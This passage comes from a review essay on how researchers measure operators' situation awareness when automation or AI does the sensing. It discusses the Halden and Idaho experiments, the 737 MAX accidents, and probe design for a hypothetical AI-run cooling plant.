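Wickens and colleagues, three of whom had written the 2014 meta-analysis, replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected that IPAQ partly measures general knowledge of the system. An operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether it is open or closed, which a person taking over needs to know.

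They also objected that the procedure system itself had never failed. The fault was a stuck relief valve, and better support may well help people deal with a fault in the plant. In the cooling plant, this would be like testing operators only on a leak that the AI diagnoses correctly, and never on a drifting sensor that misleads the AI. Endsley agreed with most of the critique but not with this objection, because she thought the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures. The experimenters say the valve did stop the automated procedure from continuing.

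The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the trade-off that the lumberjack effect predicts between routine performance and performance after a failure. Eight crews might also be too few to reveal a difference in performance after a failure. The number of crews matters less to the SA result, because the researchers did find a difference in SA, in the opposite direction from the one Wickens expected.

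However, according to Jamieson and Skraaning, the operators themselves reported more trouble with being out of the loop and worse cooperation with the system as automation increased, and both effects were statistically significant. The experimenters gave these reports little weight because the operators' performance had not changed. Wickens and his co-authors thought this was unfair because the questions were directly about the disputed effect. Operators may dislike an unfamiliar system for other reasons, but crews with years of practice may also notice a loss of control before it shows up in a small experiment.

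In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the critique and kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They reported a statistical power of 0.94 for this larger analysis, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The analysis strengthens their case on performance, but it can't resolve an objection to the SA questionnaire.

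They also complained of a double standard, because the critics rejected IPAQ as an indirect and unproven measure although the critics' own meta-analysis had accepted errors of omission and commission as signs of lost SA. The complaint is fair, but it weakens both sides' claims about SA and does not show that IPAQ measures knowledge of current values.

The argument resumed in 2024, when 15 commentaries appeared on *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), in which the two researchers argued that the field defines automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Endsley added that operators fill in IPAQ at the end, so their answers may reflect what they had worked out by then rather than what they knew when the valve stuck. The experimenters replied that the valve was a problem throughout the scenario and that professionals keep updating their understanding as they work. That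 may be true, but a score taken at the end can't show how long an operator was wrong beforehand.

Endsley doubted that the stuck valve could have surprised anyone after the first scenario. The experimenters replied that some crews never worked out what to do about it, and that others were slow to apply the solution again. She also took overlapping confidence intervals as a sign that the SA differences were weak. The experimenters were right on this point, because overlap does not show whether conditions differ when the same people work under all of them.

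Endsley further argued that higher SA under automation would not be strong evidence against the lumberjack effect, because operators with no competing tasks can give the plant the attention that automation frees. She treats both the effect and the link between SA and performance as probabilistic. This view fits the mixed results, but for a fair test, the effect's supporters would have to say in advance which tasks and conditions should lower SA, and by roughly how much.

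### When does finding no effect count as evidence?

Several of the disputed results show no significant difference, which small experiments often find even when an effect exists. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, proposed in his 2024 commentary that researchers use Bayesian statistics to distinguish between a real absence of effect and a test too weak to detect one. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, and one of the hypotheses can be that there is no effect. Loft cites a scale on which a factor above 3 is weak evidence, above 10 strong and above 100 very strong.

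Suppose, with illustrative figures, that theory predicts a fall of 10 percentage points in correct answers when the cooling plant's AI takes over the valves, and that an experiment measures a difference of zero. If the standard error, the typical error of the estimate, is 10 points, that result is only about 1.6 times as likely if there is no effect as it is if the predicted fall is real. If the standard error is 4 points, it is about 23 times as likely. Neither result would be significant in a conventional test, although the first is almost no evidence either way and the second is strong evidence against the predicted fall. Reducing the standard error from 10 points to 4 would take roughly six times as many crews.

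The experimenters worried that Bayesian results depend on subjective assumptions. In the example, if theory had predicted a fall of 5 points instead of 10, the more precise experiment would give a Bayes factor of only about 2. Conventional tests avoid this dependence only by not specifying how large an effect the experiment could have found.

### What accident records add

Endsley also responded to the nuclear experiment by arguing that experienced crews do lose SA in real operations. She sorted a published list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and judged that 58% involved lost SA or being out of the loop. She attributed 27% partly to confusion about what the automation was doing and 36% partly to difficulty directing it. Some cases fell into more than one group.

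MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) draws on a 1996 analysis by Jones and Endsley, which classified crews' situation awareness errors described in 143 incident reports from January 1986 to May 1992.

These records show that the problem also occurs outside laboratory studies of students. They can't show that SA falls as the degree of automation rises, because that would require knowing how often crews lose SA on comparable flights with less automation, including flights that end safely. Investigators also know how a flight ended when they judge what its crew knew.

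### The Idaho experiment

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) came closer to the classic design. At Idaho National Laboratory, 16 employees, four of whom had worked as process operators, ran a simulated chemical plant, keeping seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits. An earlier experiment with 101 students, who had about an hour each, had found no differences in SA, so this time the researchers gave participants about ten hours and had them show they could run the plant before testing began.

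Everyone used four versions of the system. In the manual version, they did everything themselves. In the intermediate version, the system suggested actions and carried out those they approved. In the adaptable version, they could hand sections of the plant over to the automation, and in the automatic version, the system ran everything unless they intervened. During the scenarios, customers' demands changed and pumps or their automatic controls failed, sometimes without explicit warning.

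The simulation froze three times in each 20-minute scenario. During the freezes, participants had to identify which of the seven readings were out of range at that moment (up to 7 points) and which kinds of event had occurred in the previous three minutes (up to 6 points). The table gives the average scores and how long, on average, any reading was out of range in the minute after a fault or a change in demand.

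| Version | Seconds out of range after a change in demand | Seconds out of range after a fault | Current readings (of 7) | Recent events (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 6.83 | 5.81 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | about 6.94 | 5.74 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 | about 6.94 | 5.74 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | about 6.94 | 5.73 |

The performance results look like the lumberjack effect. Automation kept the plant steadier when demand changed, but after a fault, readings stayed out of range almost three times as long as in the manual version. SA scores barely differed between versions. With automation, knowledge of current readings was slightly better and knowledge of recent events slightly worse.

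The results give little support to Le Blanc and colleagues' conclusion that, with one exception, more automation led to poorer SA. Scores on recent events differed by only 0.08 points out of 6 between the manual and automatic conditions, and the report gives no significance test for this difference. Almost everyone scored close to the maximum, which left little room for any difference to appear. The higher scores on current readings under automation may not show better SA either, because, as the researchers note, "nothing is out of range" is an easy answer when the plant is stable.

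The questions may not have measured the knowledge that mattered. They did not test comprehension or projection. Participants also answered the same short questionnaire 48 times, so they could learn to track exactly what it covered. An operator of the cooling plant could answer questions like these perfectly by reporting that no alarm had sounded, even without noticing that the tank was draining.

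Participants may have recovered more slowly in automatic mode because they had an extra step to perform, even if they had lost no SA. They had to take control of the failing pump from the automation before adjusting it, whereas in manual mode they only had to adjust it. Taking control takes time even for someone who fully understands the fault. Probes placed just after a fault could have shown whether participants were slow to understand it or slow to act.

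### Newer studies that leave SA out

Later work on automated procedures in nuclear plants doesn't settle whether awareness falls, because much of it measures something else. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) asked students with no experience of the job to work through an emergency procedure on a simulator. In one condition the system acted only when the operator approved, and in the other it acted unless the operator intervened.

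The higher degree of automation did not significantly change the overall workload that participants reported, which was 22.2 when they had to approve each action and 25.4 when they had to intervene. Their sense of time pressure rose significantly, from 19.1 to 28.1. They also reacted about a fifth faster on a secondary task, with no significant change in accuracy. The study measured trust, brain activity and heart activity, but not SA.

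*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes two related experiments for the US nuclear regulator, with a similar set of measures. Again, more automation did not consistently reduce workload, and responses were faster only in some conditions. These results do not show whether operators knew the state of the plant. Time pressure may have risen because operators had to catch a wrong action before the system carried it out, but people can feel that pressure whether or not they understand the situation correctly.

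### How much of the claim survives

There is reasonable evidence that people in laboratory tasks recover less well from failures when they have relied on more automation. The nine experiments on breakdowns found this on average, and so did the Idaho study. The evidence that SA also falls is weaker. It probably does in many tasks, given the five experiments that found a fall and the reasons for expecting one, but the average effect is borderline and combines measures of knowledge with measures of behaviour. It is still unclear whether SA falls among licensed crews in realistic control rooms. The Halden experiment is a good reason not to assume that it does, though the questionnaire used there is only weak evidence that SA rises.

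A single experiment can support opposite conclusions depending on how awareness is measured. At Halden, operators agreed more with experts about which parameters mattered but reported feeling further out of the loop. Both could be true of the same operator, who might know the procedure well but not know what the system had just done. Researchers who ask only whether "SA" went up or down will disagree about findings that don't conflict.

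The degree of automation is also hard to establish in a real plant. In another Halden project, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to verify how experts had ranked six nuclear scenarios by automation. They counted the activity of controllers, protection systems and automatic programs, and subtracted the work that people did by hand. Different formulas could produce almost any ranking. Jamieson and Skraaning also cite a US aviation report on several carriers that gave up fixed levels of automation because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale.

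A designer therefore can't infer an operator's SA from the degree of automation, and has to test the particular system. For the cooling plant, a useful experiment would compare an AI that only diagnoses faults with one that also moves the valves, while operators have other work to do. In some runs the tank would leak and the AI would diagnose it correctly. In others the level sensor would drift and cause the AI to misdiagnose the fault. Shortly after each fault, the experimenters would use unannounced probes to ask operators for the tank's true level, the reason for any change and the time left, and would separately record how quickly operators acted. If operators with the more automated version knew less only when the AI was wrong, an average over all the runs could hide this difference.

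## Which assumptions behind the tests fail when a machine does the sensing and inference?

A test with a drifting sensor works only if the experimenters score operators' answers against the actual water level in the tank. Scoring them against the display would reward operators whom the sensor had misled. The usual measures also assume that analysts can list in advance what operators need to know, that operators should hold this information in their own heads, and that good results indicate good awareness. These assumptions were reasonable when operators read the gauges and turned the valves themselves.

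### The display shows the true state

SAGAT and SPAM both need an answer key, which should come from the ground truth, the actual state of the system. A simulator records both the simulated water level in the cooling plant's tank and the simulated sensor's reading. While the sensor works, the two agree and the experimenter can use either. Once it drifts, a key built from the screen's log marks 62% as correct and the true level, 51%, as wrong. In a working plant, the experimenter may have to use the sensor's reading because there is no other record of the level.

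SPAM has an extra weakness here because it also scores response time. An operator who reads 62% off the screen in two seconds would get full marks for accuracy and a good response time, although the quick answer shows only that the number was easy to find.

In a hypothetical example, a screen shows ten values, six right and four wrong. Operator A repeats nine of them and corrects one wrong value. Operator B repeats all ten. Operator C misremembers two of the right values but corrects three of the wrong ones and repeats the fourth.

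| Marked against | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display (10 values) | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| The plant (10 values) | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| The plant, only where the display is wrong (4 values) | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| The plant, only where the display is right (6 values) | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Marking answers against the display ranks the operators in exactly the wrong order for judging who would catch a bad reading. Marking all ten values against the plant is better, but it gives A and C the same score, and the results depend heavily on how accurate the display is. Operator B, who only copies the display, gets 60% here but would get 95% if one in twenty displayed values were wrong.

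The score to report is the one on the values where display and plant differ, which is 25% for Operator A. It measures what the person adds to the machine, while the other scores mostly measure the machine. With only four such values the score is coarse, so experimenters need many runs to get a stable figure. And if the probe is "Is this reading correct?", an operator who distrusts everything will score 100% on the wrong readings. Reporting the score on the six correct values alongside it would reveal this.

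Marking an operator down for missing an error is fair only if someone could have detected it. *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I* (Kirlik and Strauss, 2003) gives the example of a coin tossed in a locked room. People outside who guess the result will be right about half the time, however attentive they are. In the cooling plant, the flow meters contradict the level sensor, so a careful operator has a chance of detecting the error. If no instrument contradicted the sensor, a score of 0% would indicate a flaw in the plant's design. Experimenters can check beforehand whether an error is detectable by giving an expert the same displays and unlimited time.

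Kirlik and Strauss also offer a way to divide an error between the equipment and the person. They start with a skill score from weather forecasting:

SS = 1 − (mean squared error of the operator's answers ÷ mean squared error of always answering with the average)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than giving the average true value every time, and a negative score is worse than that. The score splits into three terms:

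SS = r² − (r − s_Y/s_O)² − ((M_Y − M_O)/s_O)²

Here r is the correlation between the operator's answers and the true values, s_Y and s_O are the standard deviations of the answers and the true values, and M_Y and M_O are their averages. The first term measures whether the answers rise and fall with the truth. The second penalizes answers that vary too much or too little, and the third penalizes answers that are too high or too low on average.

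The correlation is then the product of five factors: how closely the sensors' data follow the plant, how much of that correspondence survives processing for display, how well the operator weighs the displayed cues, how consistently the operator picks them up, and how consistently the operator turns them into a judgement. On a submarine, for example, noisy sonar would lower the first factor and poor fusion of the sonar data the second.

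Suppose that over many runs the tank's true level has a standard deviation of 10 points, the display always reads 14 points too high, and the operator reports the displayed value. The correlation is 1 and the second term is zero, but the third is (14/10)², or 1.96. The skill score is therefore −0.96, which is worse than if the operator ignored the display and always reported the average true level.

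However, the method does not separate the faulty sensor's error from the operator's. The sensor's constant offset does not change a correlation, so it affects none of the five factors. The whole error appears in the third term, which Kirlik and Strauss treat as the operator's own tendency to over- or underestimate. An analyst can correct this by splitting the average error into the display's error about the plant (14 points) and the operator's departure from the display (0 points). This split needs much less data than the full method, which Kirlik and Strauss acknowledge needs a lot and do not recommend for every study.

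Designers can also make a wrong display easier to catch. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) assumes that automation cannot reliably detect when it doesn't match the real situation, so people have to. It advises showing the automation's output alongside related information, including data the automation does not use. In the cooling plant, that would mean showing the flow readings next to the merged level.

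Remote operation makes this more pressing, because the operator cannot look out of the window. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers ships supervised from shore, warns that sensor drift and poor calibration can mislead both the system and the operator. It also describes a bridge simulator comparison in which an operator with a camera view as well as radar data chose a more cautious and safer manoeuvre. One operator's choice is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the benefit one would hope to get from a second source.

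### The 737 MAX accidents

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, automation acted on bad sensor data. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was rule-based software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS in both accidents.

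*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes faulty angle-of-attack readings in two crashes that killed 346 people. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the difference was about 59 degrees. Skraaning (2024), in the Halden project presentation *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, points out that the automation worked as its designers intended and became uncontrollable because its input was unreliable.

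These pilots had far more warning than the operator of the cooling plant. The captain's control column shook to signal an imminent stall, and alerts came on because the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. But the warnings did not identify the faulty side. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that each side of the cockpit has its own sensors and displays, and the crew has to work out which set is right. The 737 MAX also had an alert for differing readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors, but the FAA found that it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

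A SAGAT-style test of whether the captain knew the altitude would have had the same problem as in the tank case, because the left display showed an altitude that was too low. A captain who remembered that reading exactly would have been wrong about the aircraft's altitude. Knowing that the left side was unreliable would have been more useful, even without recalling the number.

The accidents also exposed a weakness in how Boeing had tested pilots' responses. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and assessed how pilots reacted. It did not simulate the false sensor reading, so the pilots did not experience the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude alerts. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and act at once. The NTSB found that the responses of the crews on both accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight just before the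 first accident, varied and did not match this assumption.

An experimenter at the cooling plant could make the same mistake by commanding the refill valve to stay shut, which would test only whether operators notice a shut valve. To test whether they notice that the screen is wrong, the experimenter has to make the sensor drift and let that drift cause everything else, including the AI's mistaken diagnosis.

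### Analysts can list what operators need to know

Barshi and colleagues note that the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 did not know about MCAS. If analysts had written SAGAT probes beforehand by interviewing similar pilots, no probe would have covered whether MCAS was active or which sensor it was using. The pilots could not have mentioned a system they had never heard of.

Every probe technique depends on a list of what the operator needs to know. When a person runs a process by hand, much of that list follows from their actions. Automation removes many of those actions and leaves the operator mostly to deal with whatever the machine handles badly. Nobody can fully predict what a learned system will handle badly.

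Control-room researchers ran into a related difficulty before AI arrived. The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI) asks operators how key parameters have been changing, how they compare with normal, and how they will develop. These questions suit a plant with hundreds of slowly changing readings. But in the cooling plant, the true level and the displayed level are both falling by one point a minute, so an operator who trusts the 62% and one who suspects a leak will both correctly answer "falling".

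*Evaluating situation awareness in the control room* introduces the Halden project's Process Awareness and Situation Understanding measure (PASU). The paper criticises existing freeze probes for concentrating on parameter trends when crews keep track of much more. PASU's developers analysed control-room work and added probes about safety functions (what the plant must keep doing to stay safe) and about main systems such as the coolant supply and the ordinary and emergency power supplies.

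For the cooling plant, a probe about a safety function might be "Can the tank keep the pumps supplied for the next 15 minutes if nobody acts?" The operator who expects to have 22 minutes says yes. The correct answer is no, because the pumps will draw air in eight minutes. This question reveals an error that the trend question misses, and the analyst can write it without foreseeing that a sensor will drift. The pumps need water whatever goes wrong, so a list of functions is less likely to go out of date than a list of faults.

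In the first test of PASU, in a nuclear control-room evaluation, crews' overview of safety functions changed over the course of a scenario differently from their overview of the main parameters. This supports asking about both, since one score could not replace the other. The developers also report that PASU was sensitive to the phases of the scenario and related to other indicators of performance. However, they were testing their own measure, and they did not test it with a misleading AI.

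Questions about functions can also miss gaps in an operator's awareness. Skraaning includes active automation hiding a component's failure in a list of ways automation can fail as part of a larger system. Suppose the cooling plant's AI responds to the leak by opening the refill valve a little further every hour. The level stays steady and the pumps have plenty of water, so an operator unaware of the leak would answer both the trend probe and the function probe correctly. Only a question about the remaining margin, such as how much further the valve can open, would reveal the problem.

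Skraaning's list can help analysts write scenarios, because it describes types of failure that occur in many plants. It includes hidden faults, automatic systems that work against each other, and automation that operates outside the conditions its designers planned for. Test designers could also add an open question, such as "What, if anything, does not fit?", and decide before the test which answers count as correct. This would credit an operator who notices something the analysts left off the list, although open answers are harder to mark consistently.

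### Operators should hold the information themselves

Researchers who treat SA as a property of the whole system of people and equipment think SAGAT can test the wrong thing because it relies on memory. If the plant keeps a reliable record of a value and the operator can find it when it matters, memorising it is wasted effort. On this view, an assessor should study whether the right information reaches the right part of the system at the right time.

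Salmon's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Situation Awareness* (2008), develops a method for doing so and applies it to real work in military planning and energy distribution. The method represents what a team knows as a propositional network, a diagram of concepts and the relations between them. The cooling plant's network might include "flow meters suggest leak" and "leak empties tank". Analysts build the network from what people say and do, and can mark who uses each piece of information.

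Such a network could show that the plant had the flow readings but that nobody combined them with the level. A SAGAT score would not locate the breakdown so precisely. But a network built from people's remarks would include a wrong figure, such as "the tank is at 62%", as readily as the true one, so researchers would still need to check answers against the plant.

Endsley replies that a team can still lack the SA it needs even when the information exists somewhere within it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee she chaired, likewise states that it is not enough for some members to have information if the member who needs it does not.

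The 737 MAX case gives some support to both sides. The right-hand sensor was working, so the aircraft as a whole had the correct angle of attack throughout. The distributed account describes the failure well, because tracing the information through the system shows that MCAS was not using the correct reading. But having that reading on board did not help the crews, who never got a clear understanding of the fault.

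For measurement, the resolution of the dispute depends on whether anything except the operator would catch the machine's error. The operator can safely leave the exact tank level to the equipment if an independent float switch opens the refill valve whenever the tank runs low. But an operator who is the only check on the AI's estimate can't check it just by remembering it, and needs some independent grounds for judging it.

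A test can allow for this by leaving the displays on, as SPAM does, and recording whether operators check the flow meters before anyone asks about them. This would identify operators who could have found the contradiction but didn't look for it.

### How much awareness is enough?

If operators don't have to know everything, someone has to decide what they need to know. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes "maintaining or improving" SA as a common requirement in military operational testing, but says it has no standard metric. A requirement to improve SA also doesn't specify how much is enough.

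In *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) present a framework in which the SA an operator requires rises and falls during a mission, and they reject "knowing everything at all times" as the ideal. They developed the framework from interviews with 16 people who work with robots, in settings including search and rescue, apple picking, mine inspection and surgical training. They draw the required SA as a band because a person can learn something slightly early or late and still finish the job on time.

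Their framework distinguishes five ways in which actual SA can depart from what the situation requires:

| Gap | Meaning | Example in the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The operator never notices that the machine needs help | The pumps draw air before the operator suspects anything |
| Latency | The operator notices, but late | The operator recognises the leak after six minutes |
| Incomplete SA | The operator has only part of the necessary information | The operator knows that the level is falling but not why |
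| Inaccuracy | The operator misinterprets the information | The operator blames ordinary demand |
| Excess SA | The operator tracks more than the task needs | The operator memorises every valve position during a quiet shift |

Excess SA may do no immediate harm, but Senaratne and colleagues warn that it adds to mental load and can cause fatigue. A SAGAT total cannot show this excess, because it rises with every correct answer, including answers about valves the operator had no reason to watch.

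All 16 participants agreed that the required level of SA changes over time. Their agreement is limited evidence, because the interviewers had explained the concept to them and then asked how, not whether, the required level fluctuates. Fourteen of the 16 also worked in robotics research or engineering. The participants' reasons are more informative. Fourteen mentioned how critical or difficult the task was, nine danger, and eight the number of robots per person. Most said that more capable robots required less attention, but two who had worked with a robot that could change its own level of autonomy described cases where it required more, because they had to notice each change and judge whether it was appropriate.

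One finding would be risky to adopt as a standard. Ten participants linked the required SA to how robust the robot's software and hardware were, and some felt they needed less when robots consistently achieved their goals. The operator of the cooling plant would have said the same of a level display that had been right for months. People judge how much they need to know by how well the machine has done so far, and a slow drift gives them no reason to revise that judgment. Interviews can therefore help identify what affects how much SA operators need, but they are a poor basis for setting the required level.

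A safer approach is to work backwards from the harm. In the cooling plant, the pumps will draw air in eight minutes. Suppose that opening the refill valve by hand and getting enough water into the tank takes three minutes. The operator then has five minutes to recognise the need to act, which requires knowing that the supply is not secure and that the AI is not going to fix it. The operator does not need to know whether the level is 48% or 46%, because both call for the same immediate action.

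This turns a vague aim into a pass mark. An operator who recognises the need after four minutes has enough SA, but one who takes six does not. A SAGAT freeze at minute seven would not distinguish them, because both would answer correctly by then. Senaratne and colleagues consider latency the existing measure closest to what such a changing requirement needs. In the studies they describe, researchers had operators think aloud to trace how their understanding developed, and checked their comments against video of the robot and the screen. Thinking aloud may change how people work, so the timings are approximate.

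The calculation requires knowing the possible harms and how fast they develop, so it covers only hazards that analysts have thought of. It also shows that engineers can lower the requirement instead of raising operators' SA. After the 737 MAX accidents, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once for each high reading, and to leave the pilots enough control to counter it. The FAA said the aim was to keep safe flight from depending on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. An independent float switch would do something similar for the cooling plant.

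### Good results show good awareness

Some assessors infer SA from results, such as the number of targets a team finds or the time it takes to correct a fault. This is imperfect but sensible when one person does the whole job. Capable automation, however, can produce the results almost alone. Senaratne and colleagues argue that when the environment is easy or the robots are capable, even very low operator SA will not harm the team's performance.

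Suppose, for illustration, that the cooling plant's AI handles 95% of faults unaided, and that operators with good SA handle 80% of the rest while operators with poor SA handle 20%. The plant then survives 99% of faults when operators have good SA and 96% when they have poor SA. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 420 independent runs with each group, but only about a dozen if every run used a fault that the AI can't handle alone.

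Automation in this example also hides the link between SA and performance. If half the operators have good SA and half have poor SA, the correlation between SA and the plant's survival is 0.60 for faults the AI cannot handle but only about 0.10 across all faults, even though the operators and their knowledge are the same in both cases. A weak correlation in a highly automated plant is therefore no evidence that an SA measure is bad, and researchers can't validate a measure in such a plant by checking whether it predicts overall results.

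The Lion Air flights show that a good result can be misleading. On Flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and for several minutes the captain restored the trim after each push. Barshi and colleagues observe that the captain never mentioned these corrections, even when handing control to the first officer, and may not have been fully conscious of making them. The first officer did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived. Until the handover, anyone who judged the captain's SA by the aircraft's flight path would have rated it too highly.

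The aircraft's previous crew had the same fault, switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to an engineer. The crew clearly understood enough to keep flying, but their safe landing did not mean that anyone had identified the cause, and the left sensor was still reading about 20 degrees too high on the next flight.

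Performance can still be informative about an operator's awareness if the task depends on information that the operator has and the machine lacks. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), operators guided a group of simple robots towards a target and marked hazardous areas that the robots had no information about. The researchers scored performance by how close the robots got to the target. The robots' own searching also affects that score, but an operator who misses a hazard cannot rely on them to detect it. In the cooling plant, the runs in which the AI misdiagnoses the leak offer a similar test.

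Even then, as in the Idaho experiment, response times alone do not show what the operator understood, so probes are still needed. The measures differ in which of the four assumptions can make their results misleading, as the table shows.

| Measure | The display shows the true state | Analysts can list what matters | Operators should hold the information themselves | Good results show good awareness |
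|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Misleads if the answer key comes from the display | Depends on it | Depends on it, because operators answer from memory | Does not depend on it |
| SPAM | Misleads if the answer key comes from the display, and rewards quick copying | Depends on it | Depends on it less, because operators can look things up | Does not depend on it |
| SACRI | Misleads if the key comes from the display, and can miss a constant offset even if it does not | Depends on it, mainly for parameter trends | Depends on it, because operators answer from memory | Does not depend on it |
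| PASU | Misleads if the answer key comes from the display | Depends on it less, because functions outlast particular faults | Depends on it if the displays are hidden | Does not depend on it |
| SART | Misleads, because an operator who trusts a wrong display feels well informed | Does not depend on it | Depends on it, because operators rate their own understanding | Partly depends on it, because operators know the outcome when they answer |
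| Observer ratings | Mislead if the observer sees only the operator's display | Depend on it for the list of behaviours | Partly depend on it, because observers rate people | Partly depend on it, because a good outcome can colour the rating |
| Performance measures | Mislead if the results come from the faulty sensor | Depend on it only for the choice of tasks | Do not depend on it | Depend on it entirely |

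## What must operators know about the machine itself, and how can that be tested?

The AI in the cooling plant acts on its estimate of the tank's level, which may be wrong. Suppose it opens the refill valve when the estimate falls below 50% (all figures for the plant are illustrative). The estimate is 62% and falling by one point a minute, so the valve will open in 12 minutes. The tank is actually at 48%, and the pumps will draw air in eight minutes. An operator who knew the actual level might still do nothing, expecting the AI to refill the tank at any moment. To see that the refill will come four minutes too late, the operator also has to know what estimate the AI is using and what it will do next.

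*Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of awareness that people need when they work with AI. Taskwork SA is awareness of the operation, here the tank, the pumps and the leak. Agent SA is awareness of the AI system's state and reliability. Teamwork SA is awareness of how the person and the AI divide and coordinate the work. The three levels of SA apply within each kind. For agent SA, an operator can perceive that the AI is holding the valve shut, understand why, and project when the valve will open.

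Nuclear researchers in Finland had described something close to agent SA ten years earlier. In *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen (2013) defined "automation awareness" as a part of SA in which operators perceive the automation's current status, understand what it means for the plant's behaviour, and estimate its later status. They argued that good automation awareness should show in the operator's ability to act on the automation when a situation calls for it.

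To test the idea, the *Automation awareness user interface study* (2014) had 12 workers from the Loviisa nuclear plant run the periodic test of an emergency diesel generator on a simulator, in both normal and fault scenarios. They then answered interview questions and a purpose-built questionnaire. This study and *Assessment of automation awareness* (2015) both conclude that the interface matters, along with training and experience. Trend displays seemed to help, as did showing a reading together with the limits at which the automation responds to it. Twelve people are too few to establish this firmly, but the suggestion is easy to adopt. In the cooling plant, for example, a line at 50% on the level display would let an operator see how far off the next refill is.

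According to *User interface solutions for supporting operators' automation awareness in nuclear power plant control rooms*, a master's thesis from the Finnish project, operators have enough automation awareness when their understanding of the automation, their skill in using it and their willingness to cooperate with it lead to safe and efficient operation in all situations. This is a sensible goal for designers, but it is hard to use as a test standard because an operator who fails to open the valve may lack any of the three, and only understanding is awareness.

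### What agent SA consists of

The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022) lists what earlier researchers thought people should be able to see of an AI system: its mode, goals, confidence and planned actions, the raw data it takes into account, its reasons, its capabilities and limits, and the ways it might err. Six of these items are enough to write probes for the cooling plant.

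| What the operator needs to know | Probe | Correct answer | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Which mode is the AI in? | Normal | The software's log |
| Goal | What level is the AI set to stay above? | 50% | The AI's settings |
| Inputs in use | Which instrument affects the AI's level estimate most at the moment? | The level sensor | Rerunning the estimate with each input changed in turn |
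| Confidence | What confidence does the AI give for its level estimate? | 95% | The software's log |
| Limits | Would the AI detect a sensor that drifts slowly? | No | Earlier tests with drifting sensors |
| Next action | If nobody intervenes, when will the AI next move the refill valve? | In about 12 minutes | Letting the simulation run on |

The last column matters because ground truth about a machine is not always easier to get than ground truth about a tank. Experimenters can check a log to see which mode the AI was in, but no log lists which inputs mattered to a learned system, so they have to find out by changing the inputs. They can't fairly mark an operator wrong until they have established the correct answer themselves.

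An operator who gives the AI's confidence as "95%" has read the screen correctly, but that figure is 14 points too high. A second question should test whether the operator knows how often estimates with that stated confidence turn out right in conditions like the present ones. A single figure also combines several kinds of doubt, which the National Academies separate, following a model by Endsley and Jones. In the cooling plant, the level reading may be unreliable, the diagnosis of ordinary demand may be mistaken, the forecast of 22 minutes may be off, and opening the valve may not save the cooling. The AI could assign its forecast a very high probability, given its data, even when the data are wrong.

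### Knowing how the system works and knowing what it is doing

Operators need a mental model of how the AI behaves, which is fairly stable, and awareness of the AI's present state, which they have to keep updating. The question "What does the AI do with the refill valve in maintenance mode?" tests the mental model, and its answer is the same every day. "Which mode is the AI in?" tests awareness of the present state, so its answer may be different after the night shift. An operator who expects a refill while the AI is in maintenance mode may know perfectly well what the AI does with the valve in that mode but be wrong about which mode it is in.

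The distinction affects what designers should show, and when. Endsley reserves "transparency" for displays of what a system is doing now and will do next, which support SA directly. Explanations mostly cover what the system has already done, and they build mental models. The National Academies committee expects that when work is fast, explanations will help mainly with later decisions, because operators have no time to absorb them while making the current one. It also reports an opposing view, that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to review an AI's performance at all and must therefore learn what they need in training and briefings beforehand, or in reviews afterwards.

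Experimenters can test the two kinds of knowledge separately, with a written test before the simulation and probes while it is frozen. An operator who fails the written test needs training. One who passes it but does not know the current mode may need a better display or fewer other tasks.

Some freezes must happen while the AI is in an unusual state. Otherwise, an operator who always answers "normal" will be right without looking.

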